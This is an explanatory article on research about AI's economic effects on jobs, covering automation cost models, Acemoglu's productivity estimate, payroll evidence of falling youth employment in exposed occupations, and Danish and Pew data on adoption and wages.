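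### Comparing the cost of AI with wages

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the cost condition for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They chose computer vision because researchers already had good estimates of what these systems cost to build.

They went through O\*NET by hand and found 420 vision tasks, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. Through an online survey, they asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be. They then estimated the cost of a system with that accuracy and compared it with the cost of the people doing the task. A firm automates when the cost of the system is below the cost of labour. In simplified form,

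cost of system = building + data + training + Σ (maintenance + retraining + running) / 1.05^t

cost of labour = Σ 1.449 · w · v · n / 1.05^t

Here w is the annual wage, v is the task's share of the job, n is the number of workers who do it, and 1.449 adds benefits and other employer costs. Both sums cover five years, with later years discounted at 5 percent.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled food would save roughly $14,000 a year in wages, or about $95,000 over five years with benefits included. They estimate that the system would cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, or about $2.9 million in all before data and computing. By these figures, a bakery would need around 150 bakers to break even.

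In the US economy outside farming, 36 percent of jobs had at least one task exposed to computer vision, but only 8 percent had one that firms could profitably automate. Vision tasks made up 1.6 percent of labour costs, and firms could profitably automate 23 percent of that amount.

The paper takes its building cost from one case study, of a system that predicted trends over time rather than one that read images, and applies it to every task. To test how much this mattered, it changed one cost assumption at a time, which raised the share of exposed work worth automating from 23 percent to at most 33 percent. Assuming that a system was worth twice as much as the worker it replaced gave 30 percent. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share was 49 percent. So in this model, about half the exposed work stays with people even when AI is very cheap, because many firms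 have only a few workers doing each task.

That conclusion depends on each firm building its own system, and firms rarely do that with language models. They pay by use for a general model that someone else has trained, so the fixed cost of using one to draft a letter is close to zero. A Brookings article on the vision research argues that the results carry over anyway, because adapting AI to each business drives up the cost. This is plausible for an AI system that has to work inside a firm's closed accounting software, but much less so for tasks that a worker can paste into a chatbot.

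In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, model firms that can automate part of a task. Because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last, a firm may buy a fairly accurate system and leave the difficult cases to people. For a single firm, about 11 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The share rose sharply when all firms doing the same task could share one system. The drop from 23 to 11 percent comes from a different model, so it doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. If partial automation is usually the cheapest choice, as they argue, exposed workers will more often lose part of a task than all of it.

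### Acemoglu's estimate for the whole economy

The 23 percent figure had a second life in macroeconomics. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to estimate how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labour and capital. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the gain from cheaper tasks is approximately their share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post on the debate, splits this into four factors:

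productivity gain ≈ exposed share × profitable share × labour's share of cost × saving in labour cost

With Acemoglu's inputs, this is about 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.53 × 0.27, or 0.66 percent over ten years. That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, far below the forecasts from AI companies. The first two factors are the most relevant to jobs. Their product means that AI would affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of the economy within a decade.

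Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result. The table changes one at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu's value | Alternative | Gain over ten years with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 40% | 1.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 49% | 1.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53% | 100%, the highest possible | 1.2% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 3% | 0.07% |

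The 40 percent comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The paper also uses the 2023 exposure ratings, but it counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and then adds up the pay of the exposed jobs. Most of the disagreement about this input therefore probably comes from how researchers turn task ratings into a total. Newer ratings would change this input again.

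Acemoglu's profitable share is an estimate for computer vision in 2023. Of the alternatives in the table, the 49 percent is Svanberg and colleagues' extreme case for vision, and the 11 percent is the later figure for firms acting alone. Neither is an estimate for language models. Li and her co-authors expect the share to be considerably larger once they include language models.

The 3 percent is the average share of working time that Danish chatbot users saved (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025). It does not belong in the formula because it covers all of a user's working time, whereas Acemoglu's 27 percent applies only to affected tasks. The two figures are compatible if chatbots save 27 percent of the time on tasks that fill about a ninth of the week. Acemoglu took his figure from experiments with early chatbots. In METR's November 2026 pilot, a newer model cut the time for a research task by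 44 percent compared with an older one. This suggests that 27 percent is now too low for some work, though an average for the economy can't be estimated from one task.

If the exposed share is 40 percent and the profitable share 49 percent, the gain is still only 2.8 percent over ten years. Many critics therefore object to the formula more than to its inputs. The formula covers savings on existing tasks and leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster research. Acemoglu himself says the result holds only as long as AI works through task-level savings. The estimate is useful for showing how many conditions lie between exposure and economic effect, but its figure dates from 2024.

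### Young workers in exposed jobs

Economists have also looked for substitution directly, in employment records. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, with tasks that need added software counting half, and compares employment by age.

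The sample showed no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment for these young workers in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

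The shortfall has widened more slowly than the newspaper figures of 13, then 16, then 19 percent suggest. The first two came from a regression that removed shocks to individual firms. The 19 percent comes from a simpler measure, which put the shortfall at 15 percent in July 2025.

Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not let more of them go. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed jobs, though the data leave out bonuses and overtime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work with it. Youth employment fell in the first group, but the second showed no such pattern.

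The finding holds with other exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with records of Claude use and with five other scores, including the Copilot score and the 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning. With each of the five, youth employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 10 to 13 percent. But the survey by Bick and colleagues showed that the 2018 measure explains almost none of the variation in workers' actual AI use, so it's odd that it predicts the decline so well. Perhaps all the scores pick out a type of office job that would have declined anyway.

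Education is the obvious alternative explanation. In the researchers' main sample for this test, which goes back to 2018, youth employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap was 9 points and only marginally significant. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment shrank the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer significant. If the market for graduates weakened for reasons other than AI, the smaller figures are closer to the truth. But if AI is best at what universities teach, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range.

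National data show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2 points from 2022 to 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll sample. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ most on education, health and public administration. Young people may also have found work at firms outside the ADP sample, which has few small businesses. The decline for young office workers therefore looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country.

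### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. Workers in groups with high exposure, again by the 2023 ratings, normally have a risk 20 to 80 percent lower than workers in unexposed groups such as construction. The gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out in November, and the risk in exposed groups then levelled off.

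They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT. Recent graduates who went into exposed jobs seemed to have searched longer than their classmates, but that reversal disappeared when the researchers gave each class the same amount of time to find work. The main pattern in unemployment held under several other exposure scores, including one based on Claude use.

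They suggest several other causes, including rising interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a tax change that made software staff more expensive. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the US central bank's interest rate, the additional effect after ChatGPT's release became insignificant. This shows how easily a researcher could confuse the effects of higher interest rates with those of ChatGPT's release. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause, because there is only one national rate and it rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, so anything else that hurt office jobs in those years would look much the same in the regression.

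The Stanford group argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates don't explain the drop in entry-level hiring well. In a later paper, they found that the 18-point gap was unchanged after controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. But that sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of rates on software firms.

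Their own data confirm that employment in exposed jobs was changing before ChatGPT. Youth employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its earlier level by November 2022. A correction after the boom should have stopped there, but relative employment fell about another 17 points, partly while interest rates were falling.

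The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because unemployment claims mostly miss people who have never had a job, the group the payroll study found in trouble. A decline can also begin for one reason and continue for another. Gan found that occupations with more execution work had grown more slowly since 2012, which suggests that some of the pressure on office jobs began long before the recent changes in interest rates and AI. There is strong evidence that the decline did not all begin with ChatGPT, but whether AI has caused the decline since 2023 is still an open question.

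### Firms that adopted AI and firms that didn't

Exposure scores can't show which firms use AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about their AI use in late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, partly because each had at least one task that the 2023 study rated as directly exposed. Within those occupations, they compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT arrived. A different exposure score could therefore affect their results only by changing which occupations they studied.

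Adopting chatbots made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, even for people who used them every day, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent in either direction. Young workers' employment fell in exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

This is the most direct evidence that AI use had not yet caused the decline, at least in Denmark. But the data end in December 2024, when most workers had chatbots but few had agents that could complete a task alone. The comparison would also miss a firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to replace them later, or one whose clients had started using AI themselves.

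Meanwhile, work inside the firms was changing. About 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted the tools, around 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. People who adopted chatbots were also more likely to change occupations. Those who did had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than that of other workers, but they were too few to raise average earnings.

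A longer comparison even found that employment grew faster in AI-exposed occupations. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, compares average US employment in 2017–19 with that from January 2023 to June 2026. It uses Pew's own exposure score, drawn from O\*NET, and gives estimates for occupations scoring 0 and 3.5.

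| Pew exposure score | Change in men's employment | Change in women's employment | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% | −2.6% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% | +9.3% |

Pew's findings don't contradict the payroll data, because its figures start before the pandemic, and so include the boom in office hiring, and they cover all ages. Both sources find slower growth for women. According to Fortune (2026), young women in the ADP data did worse than young men at every level of exposure, but most of the difference arose because more women work in highly exposed occupations. In Pew's data, the gap between men and women comes mainly from people without a bachelor's degree.

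### Why an occupation's average can mislead

Even if employment in an occupation holds steady, the people in it may fare very differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) presents an economic model in which a job is a fixed bundle of tasks and each worker is better at some than at others. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the rest. Those who were best at the automated task lose their advantage, and those who were best at the other tasks gain.

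In a simplified example, three hypothetical accountants are each paid the average value of an hour of their work across tasks, weighted by the time they spend on each task. Before AI, they spend half their time on journal entries and half on client work. Afterwards, they spend one fifth on entries and four fifths on client work.

| Worker | Value per hour on entries | Value per hour with clients | Pay in this job before AI | Pay in this job after AI |
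|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $50 | $30 | $40 | $34 |
| Omar | $30 | $50 | $40 | $46 |
| Lena | $10 | $50 | $30 | $42 |

Suppose that after AI arrives, Dana leaves accounting for a job that pays $36 an hour, and Lena leaves a $35 job to become an accountant. Average pay in accounting rises from $40 to $44. An economist who saw only the average would conclude that AI had been good for accountants, although Dana now earns $4 an hour less.

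To estimate the size of such effects, Freund and Mann grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each. They inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages in a long-running US survey, then used the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks language models would automate. In their estimates, average wages rose in the most exposed occupations, largely because the mix of workers changed. Office workers who were best at processing information left and took large pay cuts. Those who were good with customers stayed and earned more, and the biggest gains went to newcomers whose weakness at information processing had kept them out.

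These projections depend on the model's assumptions. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it omits the response of demand, and it does not settle whether firms will regroup tasks into new jobs. The claim that averages are a poor guide to individual wages is more secure than the estimated size of any gain or loss, because it requires only that people in the same occupation have different strengths. Freund and Mann also compared language models with industrial robots, using Webb's patent scores to identify the tasks that robots automate. Skill varies more from person to person in the tasks exposed to language models, so occupational averages may hide more about individual wages than they did with robots.

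### How to read small or mixed effects

Researchers who see small effects explain them in three ways.

Some conclude that AI is a weak substitute for workers. The Danish data are the strongest support for this, because adoption there was high. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots and provided both tools and training, 93 percent of workers had used them and 28 percent used them daily, yet hours and pay didn't change. The evidence for weak substitution is much stronger for chatbots that assist a worker than for agents or for software that handles customers without an employee.

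Others think adoption is too recent for the effects to appear. Firms that adopt a major technology often spend years on training and reorganisation before output or employment responds, as they did with computers. They see the growing employment shortfall among young Americans as an early sign. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, employment has fallen furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. But those states may also have more of the industries that over-hired in the pandemic, so either AI or a correction to that over-hiring could explain the pattern.

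The remaining possibility is that the measurements are too crude. Suppose that exposed occupations lose 20 percent of their young staff and others lose none, but a quarter of the occupations that a score puts in each group belong in the other. The measured losses are then 15 and 5 percent, a gap of 10 points, which is half the real one. But a score that partly measures education can also create an apparent effect that has nothing to do with AI, so poor measurement is no reason to assume that the true effect is larger.

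Records of what firms do with AI, linked to the ages, occupations and pay of their staff, would help more than better exposure scores. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't add such records to their payroll data because ADP removes the firms' identities. The Danish registers allow this, but the published results end before agents became common. Even with such data, a fair comparison would have to account for how fast firms were already growing, because those that adopt AI early are unlikely to be typical.
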